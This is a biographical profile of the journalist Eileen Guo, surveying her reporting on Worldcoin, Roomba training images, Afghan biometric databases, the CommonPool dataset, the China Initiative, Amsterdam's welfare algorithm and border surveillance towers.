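# Eileen Guo: career and investigative technology reporting at MIT Technology Review

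## From Kabul and freelance reporting to MIT Technology Review

Eileen Guo is a journalist in Los Angeles and the senior reporter for features and investigations at MIT Technology Review, a magazine that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1899 and still belongs to it. She reports on people whose data or labour AI systems depend on, or whose safety they affect. Her articles have covered the cryptocurrency company Worldcoin, which scanned its test users' irises; household photographs taken by Roomba robot vacuum cleaners; Afghan biometric databases that fell to the Taliban; deaths near surveillance towers on the US-Mexico border; and the companion chatbot Nomi. Companies and government agencies hold most of the records on these subjects, and outsiders can seldom check what they say about consent or safety, but her reporting provides some of the missing evidence.

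Several of these stories use the same few terms. Training data are the images, text or other records from which an AI system learns to recognise patterns. Data annotation is the human work of labelling images, text or audio so that an AI system can learn from them. A data supply chain is the sequence of companies and workers that personal data pass through between collection and use in an AI system. Biometric data are measurements of the body, such as iris scans, fingerprints or face images, used to identify a person. Biometric data can also be training data, as when a company uses face images to teach a system to recognise faces.

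### Kabul

Guo earned her bachelor's degree at Tufts University in Massachusetts. On her website, she describes her first career as international development. She spent two and a half years of it in Kabul, where she co-founded Impassion Afghanistan. Ahmed (2020), in *MIT Tech Review hires Guo as senior reporter*, describes Impassion Afghanistan as a social enterprise that supplied social media and mobile services to governments, international organisations, businesses and communities, and identifies Guo as its managing partner.

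The World Economic Forum, which lists her as an alumna of its Global Shapers network, credits her with designing the first Afghan Social Media Summit and Paiwandgah, a citizen journalism platform. It also calls Impassion the country's first digital agency and Paiwandgah its largest platform of the kind. Member profiles tend to draw on what members supply, so these superlatives deserve some caution. The work itself is not in doubt, and it gave her an unusual perspective because she had provided digital services to the sort of institution whose technology projects she would later investigate, in a country whose biometric databases she reported on in 2021.

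### Freelance work and who paid for it

According to Ahmed, Guo freelanced for six years before October 2020, so she started in about 2014. She made radio pieces and wrote for outlets including Wired, National Geographic, The New York Times, The Washington Post, FiveThirtyEight and the South China Morning Post. Her subjects included ginseng poaching in West Virginia, salmon farming in Scotland, the Sichuan earthquake ten years on, mountaineering in Afghanistan and protest in Hong Kong. She reports in English, Spanish and Mandarin.

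Grants helped pay for her reporting. The International Women's Media Foundation supported her in 2017 and 2018. In 2020 she received money from the Fund for Investigative Journalism and the Fuller Project, a newsroom that covers women. She was also an Ida B. Wells fellow that year at Type Investigations, which supports investigative reporting. The Pulitzer Center, another funder of journalism, lists her as a grantee.

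The Fund for Investigative Journalism supported Guo's August 2020 report for FiveThirtyEight on the more than 315,000 would-be citizens whose naturalisation interviews had stalled in the pandemic and who might therefore be unable to vote in November. With the Fuller Project, she reported for The Washington Post on mental health care in a California women's prison. According to 2016 figures, women made up 4% of the state's prisoners but 11% of its prison suicides.

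After the 2016 presidential election, most American reporters concentrated on false news on Facebook, Twitter and Google and ignored WeChat, the Chinese messaging app that many Chinese Americans used. Guo's earlier article for Wired, *How WeChat Spreads Rumors, Reaffirms Bias, and Helped Elect Trump* (2017), traced the problem on WeChat to the app's design. Stories travel quickly within and between chat groups, but the app gives little prominence to their sources. Readers therefore judge a story by their trust in the friend who forwarded it last, rather than by the evidence for it.

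That year she also interviewed Xie, the publisher of a pro-Trump WeChat blog called Chinese Voice of America. She returned to him in *Censored by China, under attack in America* (2020), one of her first stories for MIT Technology Review. Xie's blog took talking points from right-wing American outlets and adapted them for its readers. One article spread a rumour that a ban on pork had quietly begun across the United States, which suited the blog's audience because pork is important in their cooking.

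Six months after the Wired article, Columbia Journalism Review's *How misinformation spreads on WeChat* (2017) also treated the app as a neglected channel for election rumours and put its monthly users at 889 million. None of this settles the last part of Guo's headline, because working out how many votes false stories on WeChat moved is much harder than explaining how they survive there.

For *ICE and the Banality of Spin*, a 2019 article in Topic Stories, Guo worked almost entirely from documents. In mid-2018, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, was at the centre of a national argument over the separation of families at the border. Guo scraped the agency's press releases from the web, read them and built a database of 3,457. She explains that she chose press releases because public relations staff write them to look like news, in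 the hope that newspapers will copy them whole. Her example is a 1906 statement for the Pennsylvania Railroad, issued after a crash that killed 50 people, which The New York Times printed word for word.

Press releases are better evidence of how an agency wants to appear than of what it does, so Guo used ICE's to study how its people justified their actions and how they saw the immigrants they pursued. Her title calls this routine spin. At MIT Technology Review she again built a database from official records, this time to examine the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage.

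For her rosewood investigation, Guo traveled to Guatemala in 2019 to see whether international trade controls had helped the country's forests. Rosewood is a dense tropical timber used in guitars, marimbas and, mainly in China, expensive furniture. In 2016 Guatemala had led a successful campaign to list all 300 species under Appendix II of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered wildlife. Appendix II permits trade only under controls.

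Guo's *The fight to protect the world's most trafficked wild commodity* (2019) opens in the department of Izabal, where a man measures an illegally cut log and judges it young because it is less than 16 inches around. She found that Chinese demand was feeding a crisis in the rosewood trade, which was larger than the trades in ivory, rhino horn and pangolin scales combined. Forest rangers faced foreign furniture makers at one end of the trade and poor villagers at the other. The blog post *black market in rosewood* (2019) drew on her report to argue that bans in general are hard to enforce where local people do not support them. Ten days after National Geographic published the article, the treaty's members loosened the rules slightly, exempting finished musical instruments and small finished goods under 10 kilograms per shipment.

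### The post at MIT Technology Review

Guo joined the magazine in October 2020 as "Senior reporter, tech policy, ethics and social issues", according to the staff list in MIT Technology Review's *Our mission* from Gideon Lichfield's time as editor in chief. The World Economic Forum gives the same title. Ahmed's hiring notice of 16 October has "social justice" instead of "social issues", but the employer's own wording is the better guide.

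She later became senior reporter for features and investigations. The masthead of MIT Technology Review's January/February issue, *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026), lists her in that post. She still held it on 22 September 2026, when Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Investigation Documents Deaths Along US Border's "Virtual Wall"* (2026) named her among the speakers at an event on the border investigation.

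### The Diamandis conference

Four months into the job, Guo broke a story that shows how she works, though it had little to do with AI. It was about the annual Abundance 360 Summit, which Peter Diamandis held indoors in Culver City in late January 2021, when intensive-care wards in Southern California were full and the state forbade gatherings of any size. Diamandis is an entrepreneur with a Harvard medical degree who chairs the XPrize Foundation, which runs innovation contests, and co-founded Covaxx, a covid-19 vaccine developer. About 30 patrons, whose memberships cost $30,000 a year, attended in person. By his count, at least 84 people were there, including speakers and staff.

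Guo explained how she reported the story in an interview with the science-writing site The Open Notebook, whose *Storygram* (2021) reprints the article with notes. She received a tip on a Tuesday, and the story ran that Saturday, 13 February. She began with people at the edge of the event and worked inwards, so that Diamandis would have less time to discourage others from talking. She offered anonymity to several sources who feared retaliation, but asked them for documents rather than quoting their unsupported claims.

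The material she obtained included a 30 November email in which Singularity University's head of content warned Diamandis that an in-person event looked like "a PR crisis waiting to happen". It also included screenshots of a 29 January staff group chat in which the summit's executive director told employees, after the first positive tests, that attendees and vendors would get no more emails. She put all of it in one long timeline alongside the public health orders.

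An hour before Guo was due to interview him, Diamandis published his own account on his blog. He wrote that he was "humbled and pained", described the precautions and recast the conference as a studio broadcast with a live audience. In that hour, Guo called Film.LA, which handles filming requests for Culver City, and learned that nobody had applied for a permit. She also found that Diamandis gave a total of 24 infections, but his categories added up to 21: 12 patrons, four faculty members and five staff. He could not explain the gap. When she put a figure of 32 to him, he said it was probably low if relatives were counted. "At least 21" is therefore a minimum based on the organiser's own numbers.

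Diamandis defended the event by pointing to its testing. The Republic's *California conference in 'immunity bubble' spreads COVID-19* (2021), an Associated Press account, reports his figures of 452 tests over four days, with one person testing positive before arrival and being kept out. But the virus can incubate for several days before a test detects it, and the organisers had neither asked guests to quarantine beforehand nor enforced masks. Diamandis's own figures support this criticism, since none of the 35 audiovisual crew members, who wore masks throughout and kept to a corner of the office, fell ill.

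He wrote, "I was wrong," and told Guo that he had "screwed up". He would not say on the record whether he had known that the event broke state rules. He conceded that nobody had reported the cases to the health department, citing his own illness and that of his staff.

A Culver City official said that the event had probably violated health orders but that the city planned no fine. Guo says on her website that her story led the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health to reopen an inquiry. County officials had visited the XPrize office three days before she published, so the article may have revived an inquiry that had already begun.

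She followed it with an article about a private webinar where attendees heard recommendations for bogus covid-19 treatments, including colloidal silver and amniotic fluid. A company that Diamandis had co-founded sold the treatments. Guo checked state medical board files for the doctors involved and found that one had a disciplinary record. She told The Open Notebook that she did not think to search the federal courts' database, and Bloomberg was first to report an FBI charge against the same doctor.

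### Her beat and the people she works with

As a freelancer, Guo described her beat as "inequality, injustice, and unintended consequences". She writes on her website that the description still fits, now with technology as the subject, and that the industry often entrenches existing injustices. A reader may fairly wonder whether she looks for stories that confirm this view. As a safeguard in the Diamandis interview, she had editors review her questions beforehand to make the wording as neutral as possible, and she pressed him for his side even after he had blocked her number. The documents matter more, because a hostile reader can judge an email without sharing her views.

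Most of her larger investigations have been collaborations. When the people affected live abroad, she has worked with journalists who know the place. She reported on the Afghan databases with Hikmat Noori, an Afghan journalist, and on Worldcoin with Adi Renaldi, an Indonesian journalist, as part of a team that interviewed more than 35 people in six countries. She worked on the China Initiative database with Jess Aloe and Karen Hao, then the magazine's senior reporter for AI. She and Hao had already reported in December 2020 on a Stanford algorithm that passed over frontline doctors when it allotted the first covid-19 vaccines.

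The border investigation took the method furthest. Its main article, *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026), came out of a 15-month collaboration with Times of San Diego, a local newsroom. James O'Donnell covers AI for MIT Technology Review. According to *MIT Technology Review Investigation Maps Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (Newsroom America, 2026), the reporters merged datasets from humanitarian and digital-rights groups with new records from more than a dozen agencies. Much of the evidence thus came from organisations that had been counting deaths and mapping towers for their own purposes.

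## How personal data are collected for identity systems and AI

Four of Guo's investigations trace personal data from the people they describe to the databases that store them. Afghan recruits, Worldcoin's test users and Roomba testers had all given some form of agreement, but nobody asked the people in CommonPool, a collection of images copied from the web. A signature alone does not establish informed consent, which requires a person to understand what an organisation will collect, who will see it and how they will use it.

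### The Afghan army and police payroll

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, reports spread that they had captured HIIDE devices, handheld scanners that American troops had used to collect Afghans' biometric data. Later that month, Guo and Noori reported in MIT Technology Review's *The Afghan biometric databases abandoned to the Taliban* that the scanners were a smaller danger than the abandoned databases. They wrote that the devices gave only limited access to the records because they sent raw data to a classified Pentagon database and received lists of wanted people in return.

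The larger danger was the Afghan Personnel and Pay System, or APPS, which the interior and defence ministries used to pay the police and army. SIGAR, the US watchdog for spending on Afghan reconstruction, says the Defense Department ordered the software in March 2016 to make payroll corruption harder. One common fraud was drawing wages for "ghost soldiers" who did not exist.

People who knew the system estimated that it held half a million records, each with at least 40 fields. Associated Press' *High-tech US-made Afghanistan databases fall into Taliban's hands* (2021) gives a higher figure of more than 700,000 people. A record included the recruit's career, the names of his father, uncles and grandfathers, and the two tribal elders who had vouched for him. A police application form even included a question about the applicant's favourite fruit and vegetable. An ID number linked each record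 to a biometric profile in a separate Interior Ministry database.

This payroll supplied names of people to look for, including relatives and guarantors, whereas a scanner only helps identify someone already standing in front of it. The payroll also had no procedure for deleting anyone's records, even after the person left the force or the government fell.

A Defense Department spokesperson replied that the US had taken "prudent actions" and that the data were not at risk of misuse, but gave no details. APPS also worked badly, which gave more reason to hope that the data would not be misused. By August 2019 it had cost $38 million and still had no direct connection to the Finance Ministry, which paid the salaries. That year the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) recommended a plan to address what the contractor had failed to deliver.

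One of Guo and Noori's sources said he would not be surprised if the Taliban had searched APPS, but their article did not show that this had happened. Human Rights Watch later examined six such systems, including APPS, and interviewed a man whose fingerprints had been checked to see if he was military. The people checking said they would kill him if he was, but they found no match. The Human Rights Watch report links to Guo and Noori's article, and EFF, a digital rights group, also drew on the article's distinction between the scanners and the payroll.

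### Worldcoin's test users

Worldcoin, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, planned to give a new cryptocurrency to everyone on earth. To stop people claiming twice, it used iris patterns, which differ from person to person, to recognise anyone who had already signed up. Its representatives carried a metal sphere called the orb, which photographed people's eyes and turned the iris pattern into a code for comparison with earlier ones. The orb also photographed the face and body, and the company's consent form mentioned radar readings of heartbeat and breathing.

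In April 2022, Guo and Renaldi described how Worldcoin found its first half-million test users. Its representatives visited villages in West Java for a day or two, as well as campuses, metro stops and markets in two dozen countries, most of them in the developing world. According to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Worldcoin’s First Half-Million Test Users Are Treated More Like Unconsenting Subjects*, they offered cash, Worldcoin tokens, AirPods or promises of future wealth, and sometimes paid local officials. They gave people little information about what the company really wanted.

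The payments matter because people had so little other information on which to base their decision. Payment alone does not invalidate consent, since medical researchers also pay volunteers. In *Common Sensing*, Steyerl lists the article's main findings as deceptive marketing, exploited workers, a failure to obtain informed consent and the collection of more biometric data than Worldcoin acknowledged.

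BuzzFeed News had published a separate investigation a day earlier, which deserves equal credit. Its reporters obtained confidential documents suggesting that the field test was most valuable to Worldcoin as preparation for a different business, proving to websites that an anonymous user is a real person. According to BuzzFeed News, Worldcoin had stored almost half a million iris scans. The company promised to anonymise and delete users' biometric data once its systems were perfected, but set no date.

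According to Protos' *People who donated their eyeballs to Worldcoin feel cheated*, BuzzFeed also found that local operators earned $3 in Tether, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, for each person they signed up. The rate apparently rose to $6 if they reached 500 a week. These terms gave operators an incentive to rush sign-ups rather than take time over a privacy notice. Many operators complained of unpaid commission, and some faced angry users whose tokens had never arrived. The offer to users changed from $20 worth of Worldcoin, with 10% up front, to 25 tokens with no public price.

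The few dozen interviews by Guo's team show that these problems occurred, but not how common they were among half a million users. The BuzzFeed investigation makes it harder to blame them on a few bad operators. Alex Blania, Worldcoin's chief executive, told Guo and Renaldi that there had been some friction, which he attributed to a young company running a test. That may explain late payments, but it is a weaker answer on consent, because an iris scan taken in a test is as permanent as any other.

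Worldcoin had about 2 million sign-ups by its official launch in July 2023, according to The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system*. Kenya suspended the scans within days. Spain's data protection agency ordered a temporary halt in March 2024, and in May Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told the company to stop. In December 2024 the Bavarian regulator ordered it to provide a proper way of deleting iris data. The project, which had renamed itself World in October 2024, still opened in the United States in 2025.

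No regulator is known to have relied on Guo and Renaldi's article. The Spanish agency said it was acting on complaints about poor information, the scanning of minors and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. The first complaint closely matches what the two reporters had found, but people in Spain could have complained without reading the article.

### The Roomba images

The Roomba case shows most clearly how consent can fail even when everyone has signed. A robot vacuum with a camera has to tell a sock from a power cable, and its maker trains it to do so with labelled pictures. Pictures from real homes work best because, according to the December 2022 article extracted in beSpacific's *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet*, the most realistic data sets are the most useful.

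iRobot, which makes the Roomba, therefore put development versions of its J7 series into the homes of employees and recruited testers. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) summarises what happened next. In 2020 the company sent images to Scale AI, a San Francisco firm that contracts workers around the world to label data. Some of these workers, in Venezuela, shared pictures in private groups on Facebook and the chat app Discord, where they talked about their jobs. Guo obtained 15 of the screenshots. One showed a young child, another a woman sitting on the toilet.

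Before the leak, iRobot had a good reputation for privacy. According to *iRobot Roombas*, an entry in the Mozilla Foundation's consumer guide, Consumer Reports had ranked its vacuums best for privacy and security in 2021. A security firm that Mozilla hired to test one in 2022 also found no problems. Such tests look for ways an outsider could break in, but these pictures leaked from people whose job was to look at them.

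iRobot's main defence was that no customer was involved. Colin Angle, its chief executive, wrote on LinkedIn that the images came from "paid data collectors and employees" who had signed consent agreements, and that the company needed such data to train its robots. It would not show Guo the agreements, citing "legal reasons". After the first article, nearly a dozen participants came forward, and several gave her their copies. Her follow-up, MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), compares the text with what they had understood.

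The main document was a "global test agreement" of about 1,300 words. Half a dozen people who had signed between 2019 and 2022 supplied similar versions. Under the agreement, testers accepted that iRobot could use text, video, images and audio for "internal training, including machine learning and object detection". iRobot promised to vet outside vendors for privacy and security and hold them to strict confidentiality. The company also told testers to expect filming during cleaning, and encouraged them to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the robot's way.

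None of the agreements Guo obtained explicitly mentioned that other people would look at the pictures. An engineer may infer human labelling from the term "machine learning", but most people have no reason to make the connection. One tester assumed the recordings were for internal checks when something went wrong. Another, whom Guo calls B, expected company staff to do the tagging. Greg, a software engineer who had tested more than 50 products, knew humans would review some images but thought they would handle only the exceptions.

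Testers also knew little about where the images would go. The agreement warned participants outside the United States that iRobot might process their data in countries with weaker protection, but it had no such warning for Americans. Several of them were surprised to learn that their data had gone abroad.

Some of the misunderstanding was the testers' own fault. One admitted to skimming the terms and missing the part about third parties. B assumed they were standard boilerplate and "just wanted a free product". He received a $30 gift card for three months of daily recording and had to return the vacuum. But people who said they had read everything were also unclear.

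Igor, who works in IT for a bank, thought iRobot had handled disclosure responsibly. He had understood that the robot would film his home and that someone would tag the footage, and he pointed to a prominent sticker on the device about video recording. His view is the best evidence for iRobot because it shows that a careful reader could understand what would happen, although Igor, who said he was not "an average internet user", also relied on knowledge that the agreement did not contain. He considered security a separate matter from consent, and wrote that the agreement did not excuse a system that let a contractor export the images.

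James Baussmann, an iRobot spokesman, replied that the global agreement covered many kinds of tests and that tests involving annotation had their own terms. He also said the company could not be sure Guo's sources had taken part in the work behind the leaked images. The objection is fair, because the terms for the 2020 project may have been clearer, but iRobot could have settled the matter by releasing them.

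Albert Fox Cahn, who directs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, pointed out to Guo that even perfect terms would have left a problem, because one person signed for a machine that filmed everyone in the house. Asking the tester to keep children out of view makes a volunteer responsible for protecting them, several times a week for weeks.

iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after Guo asked about the photographs in autumn 2022. This is the clearest consequence of her reporting on the company. iRobot also said that it had notified the people in the 15 images, but it did not answer when MIT Technology Review asked whether it would tell other participants. US law gave it little reason to. In a passage reposted as Kowatek's *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet*, the privacy specialist Justin Brookman explains that federal and state authorities can act against deceptive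 or unfair practices, but that the law defines both narrowly and requires proof of harm for the second.

### Amazon's bid for iRobot and the standards on AI bias

Guo has said that her reporting sparked the European Union's antitrust investigation of Amazon's bid for iRobot. The dates are consistent with her claim, since Amazon announced the bid in August 2022, her first Roomba article appeared that December, and the European Commission opened an in-depth investigation in July 2023. But the Commission must review any merger above certain turnover thresholds, so Amazon would have faced a review even without her reporting.

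The Commission's stated concerns were also about competition. It feared that Amazon could remove rival vacuum makers from its marketplace or make them harder to find, and that data from iRobot's users could give Amazon an advantage over other online sellers. Its formal objections in November 2023 focused on the rival vacuum makers. The companies abandoned the deal in January 2024.

The case therefore involved personal data, but as a commercial asset. The stated grounds did not include leaked photographs or poor consent. Guo's articles may have made officials more alert to what a Roomba records, but the claim that they prompted the investigation is unproven and, given the Commission's own account, unlikely.

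She has also linked her work to US standards on AI bias, but this claim remains unconfirmed. Her 2020 article with Hao on Stanford's vaccine algorithm comes closest to that subject, though the similarity does not connect it to any particular standard.

### CommonPool

Guo's July 2025 article on DataComp CommonPool differs from the others because outside researchers made the discovery. CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that its curators released in 2023 to train AI systems that handle pictures and text. They took the image links from snapshots of the web made between 2014 and 2022. The DataComp collections had more than two million downloads by the time Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined CommonPool's contents in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*.

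The researchers took a random sample of 12.8 million entries, a thousandth of the dataset. About a fifth of the image links no longer worked. Software read any text in the remaining images and flagged possible personal details, but it mistook random strings of digits for account numbers, so the researchers checked flagged items by hand before counting them. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, Social Security numbers and birth certificates. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

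Hong and colleagues' count of résumés shows how they extrapolated from a sample. A keyword search produced 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 remained after they removed fakes and anything that was not a legible résumé or cover letter. They then searched for the people online and accepted a match only when at least three details agreed, such as job title, city and graduation year, which left 168. Multiplying by a thousand gives about 168,000 in the full collection, and after allowing for sampling error they put the minimum at 136,000. The true number is probably higher, because they searched mainly in English and could not match people who had no public profile.

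The curators had warned that sensitive data were "highly likely" to be present, and they tried to limit the damage with a download script that blurs any face detected by an algorithm called SCRFD. In their tests, SCRFD missed roughly one face in ten. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images and found 1,445 in which it detected a face and SCRFD did not. They confirmed by hand that 854 of these, or 0.854% of the sample, contained real human faces. At that rate, SCRFD would have missed faces in about 109 million images across CommonPool.

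Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels, so a stranger would struggle to identify someone from the face alone. But some were sharp, and 52 of the 854 images came with a name. Blurring faces also leaves a home address on a résumé visible, and anyone who downloads the collection can turn the blurring off.

*A major AI training data set contains millions of examples* (Guo, 2025) brought the audit to a wider public. Guo wrote that the collection probably includes millions of images of passports, credit cards, birth certificates and other documents with personal information, and that the researchers put the total, including faces, in the hundreds of millions. The audit's summary gives minimum totals for résumés and unblurred faces but only lists the kinds of identity documents found, so the "millions" in her opening sentence is less well supported than the figure for faces.

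Many of the people in CommonPool had put the material online themselves for another purpose. Someone who posted a résumé in 2015 to find a job could hardly have agreed to train image generators that did not yet exist. The collection's host offers a tool for removing personal data, but it helps only people who already know they are in the collection. Deleting the original may not help either. Hong and colleagues traced one Social Security number to a military document on a social media account in the person's own name, but CommonPool had taken its copy from a different website.

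## Testing government programmes against their records

Guo has also examined government programmes by comparing their officially stated aims with their records. Access varied widely. The US Justice Department changed its public list of cases while she was asking about it, and Amsterdam showed reporters a fraud-detection model that it had hoped would be fair. The US Border Patrol does not formally investigate whether its surveillance towers should have detected the people who died near them, so she and her colleagues had to assemble much of that record themselves.

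### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 with ten priorities, including economic espionage and foreign influence. It never defined what made a case part of the programme. Guo had followed such investigations since 2019, when inquiries into cancer researchers in Houston became public. She thought civil rights groups and the department were not addressing each other's arguments. So she, Aloe and Hao decided to judge the programme by the department's own statements, much as she had with ICE's press releases.

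Guo and Aloe described the work in a podcast interview, The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (2021). The Justice Department had a web page linking to dozens of press releases about arrests, indictments and sentences. Some defendants appeared in several releases, while other releases named only one of several people charged together. Aloe worked out which prosecution each release referred to and looked up the court files in PACER, the federal courts' online records system. The releases did not always match the court files. The reporters also interviewed current and former officials, and added cases that the department had acknowledged as part of the initiative but did not list, such as that of MIT professor Gang Chen.

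The reporters published the resulting list of 77 cases in December 2021. The Justice Department could hardly disown these cases, since it had announced them itself as part of the China Initiative. The reporters knew the list was incomplete, and it left out people whom the government had investigated but never charged. By October 2021, the National Institutes of Health alone had contacted institutions about 226 scientists.

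Only 19 of the 77 cases, about a quarter, included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. Another 23 were research integrity cases, which usually concerned an academic's undisclosed foreign ties or funding. These counts support the reporters' main criticism that the programme had drifted away from espionage. They don't show what investigators first suspected, because prosecutors charge what they think they can prove. Officials told Guo they were worried about "nontraditional collectors", researchers and contractors who might each pass on small pieces of information that became valuable in combination. Even so, The Wire China, which drew on the database and directed its readers to the spreadsheet, noted that prosecutors had formally accused only one of about 20 indicted academics of stealing secrets.

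Of the 148 people charged, 130 (88%) were of Chinese heritage. Aloe said this showed that the programme disproportionately affected people of Chinese descent, but that numbers could hardly prove racial profiling, which depends on intent. The total also includes alleged state hackers in China, whose heritage is weak evidence of how the FBI chose which American academics to investigate. A better test of profiling would take researchers who had broken the same disclosure rules and compare those whom prosecutors pursued with those they did not.

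The conviction figures are easier to misread because 95 of the 148 people still had cases pending. Courts had convicted 40 of the 148, or 27%, and the podcast's host compared "about a quarter" with a historical conviction rate of 91% in espionage cases. Of the 53 people whose cases had ended, 40 had been convicted, or about 75%. That is much closer to 91%, though still below it, and the first cases to finish may not resemble the rest.

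The 27% measures how little the programme had achieved in court after three years. Many of the pending cases had stalled because the defendants were abroad, and US courts rarely try people in their absence. Aloe gave the Equifax data breach as an example. Nobody disputed that the department should pursue the hackers, but they were very unlikely ever to appear in an American courtroom.

Academics mostly lived in the United States, so they could be brought to court, and their cases ended in very different ways. Several professors had pleaded guilty by December 2021, often to false statements or tax offences. Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, the first academic to stand trial, was acquitted after a mistrial that reflected badly on the FBI's conduct. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Qing Wang, a Cleveland Clinic researcher. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber later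 in December 2021. Scientific American's *The Controversial China Initiative Is Ending, and Researchers Are Relieved* reports that the government abandoned its case against Chen in January 2022 after conceding that he had not been obliged to disclose the affiliations at issue.

Andrew Lelling, the former US attorney for Massachusetts, told the reporters that he counted guilty pleas as successes even when the original suspicion had been more serious. He also thought the programme had gone too far. He said scientists had got the message about disclosure and there was no need to prosecute another 23 of them.

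MIT owns the magazine and employed Chen, so the reporters had a conflict of interest to declare. They published disclosures about the university and themselves, along with an explanation of their method. Readers could also check the spreadsheet against the court files.

After the reporters asked for comment, the department removed 17 cases with 39 defendants from its page, added two cases with five defendants, and filled in missing trial and sentencing results. The department called this routine maintenance, but Guo was fairly confident that the questions had prompted the changes. She had been puzzled by the case of a man convicted of financing a turtle-smuggling ring between New York and Hong Kong. She had read the press release over the phone with a former senior official, who could not work out why the case was on the list. Deleting a case like that makes the list more accurate, but the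 department also deleted Hu's case, which its original press release still described as part of the initiative.

Matthew Olsen, the new head of the department's National Security Division, ended the programme on 23 February 2022. Michigan Public (2022) reported that he had ordered a months-long review, and quoted him as saying, "I have concluded that this initiative is not the right approach." In his speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said he had returned to the department only in November. By then Hu had been acquitted, and professors and civil rights groups were campaigning against the programme. The database gave critics firmer numbers, but there is no evidence that it decided the outcome. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, still lists it as a research source.

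The Heritage Foundation, a conservative policy institute, defended the initiative. Supporters of the initiative could point out that, by the department's count, about 80% of federal economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. That is a good argument for pursuing Chinese espionage, but a weaker one for the research integrity cases, which outnumbered those with espionage-law charges in the database. Olsen did not rule out prosecuting more academics, but gave his division an "active supervisory role" in deciding on those cases.

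By June 2026, some lawyers believed that the programme had returned without its name. *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) quotes Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, who told a panel that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) reports the same view from immigration lawyers and activists. These lawyers and activists see cases that outsiders do not, but they also represent or campaign for the people under investigation. Fisher said that most of the inquiries had not led to charges. Without charges there are few press releases or court files, so the method used in 2021 would miss most of these inquiries.

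### Amsterdam's welfare model

A fraud algorithm had played a major role in a Dutch childcare benefits scandal in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families and the government resigned. Another, in Rotterdam, ranked welfare recipients using factors that included their clothing and fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Lighthouse, a nonprofit newsroom, had investigated the Rotterdam system. In 2023, Amsterdam officials told its reporters that the city was building a fair alternative and gave them unusual access to it.

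Guo joined that investigation for MIT Technology Review, and the Dutch newspaper Trouw was the third partner. She wrote the magazine's article, *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), with Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun of Lighthouse.

The model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications. It was trained on earlier investigations, and a high score meant that an application resembled those in which caseworkers had found something wrong. A person then investigated, and the model did not determine who received benefits, so the city tried to measure how often it wrongly flagged people for investigation when their applications were in order. By this measure, the model is biased if it wrongly flags 10% of honest applicants in one group and 5% in another, even if its inputs don't include which group anyone belongs to.

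In tests, the first version wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often. The developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less, until the difference had largely gone. They then piloted the model on real applications. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025), a summary of the project, reports that biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and that the city scrapped the system as a result.

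Reweighting can fail like this because it balances the model using old cases. New applicants may differ from the people caseworkers chose to investigate in the past, and a correction for nationality may not correct for sex. Developers can keep adjusting the model, but they have to test each fix again on people who are applying for money to live on.

Supporters of such systems argue that they let public services do more with less and recover money lost to fraud, according to an extract from the article in Information for Practice. They could also treat Amsterdam's pilot as a success of sorts, since the city looked for bias, found it and stopped the pilot. But the city's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, had objected to screening applicants as potential fraudsters at all, and better statistics would not have answered that objection. One failed pilot cannot show that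 a fair model is impossible, but it is stronger evidence than the earlier scandals, which often involved systems too badly designed to show much about whether a careful attempt could work.

### Dying on Camera

The magazine and Times of San Diego published the border investigation, "Dying on Camera", on 21 September 2026. It is about towers that the Border Patrol uses mainly to find and catch people. Rescue is a secondary purpose, but the companies that build the towers do claim that they serve it. When the defence company Anduril (2024) announced its 300th autonomous tower, it credited its systems with "successful law enforcement, humanitarian, and force protection outcomes".

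Anduril's towers scan for movement with radar, then point a camera at it. Software judges whether the object is a person, and the system alerts agents. Many older towers, made by General Dynamics, carry daylight and infrared cameras that can reportedly detect someone up to 7.5 miles away, according to EFF. A tower can save a person in trouble only if the person is within range and in the camera's view, the system detects them, and agents reach them in time. The reporters had good data on range and some on the cameras' views, but relied mostly on interviews for detection and rescue.

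To measure range, the reporters matched nearly 4,000 places where people had found human remains with the positions and installation dates of nearly 600 towers. Texas was the largest gap in the data because the state does not publish such records and leaves death investigations to its counties. From July 2025, the reporters sent requests to sheriffs in 17 Texas counties. Fourteen supplied usable records, and MIT Technology Review took more than 1,500 cases from these files, which ran to more than 4,000 pages. Some counties charged between $300 and $1,300. Other records were incomplete or lost. The humanitarian group Humane Borders supplied more than 1,700 cases from Arizona, and another group, No More Deaths, supplied much of the rest.

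MIT Technology Review found that more than 1,050 people died within a tower's advertised range between 2015 and early 2026. Nearly two-thirds of the towers had at least one death within range. More than 110 of the people died within range of autonomous towers that Anduril had built since 2021.

These totals probably leave out some deaths, because three Texas counties supplied no usable data and some bodies in the desert are never found. The analysis also covered fewer than the 803 towers that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, counted in June 2026.

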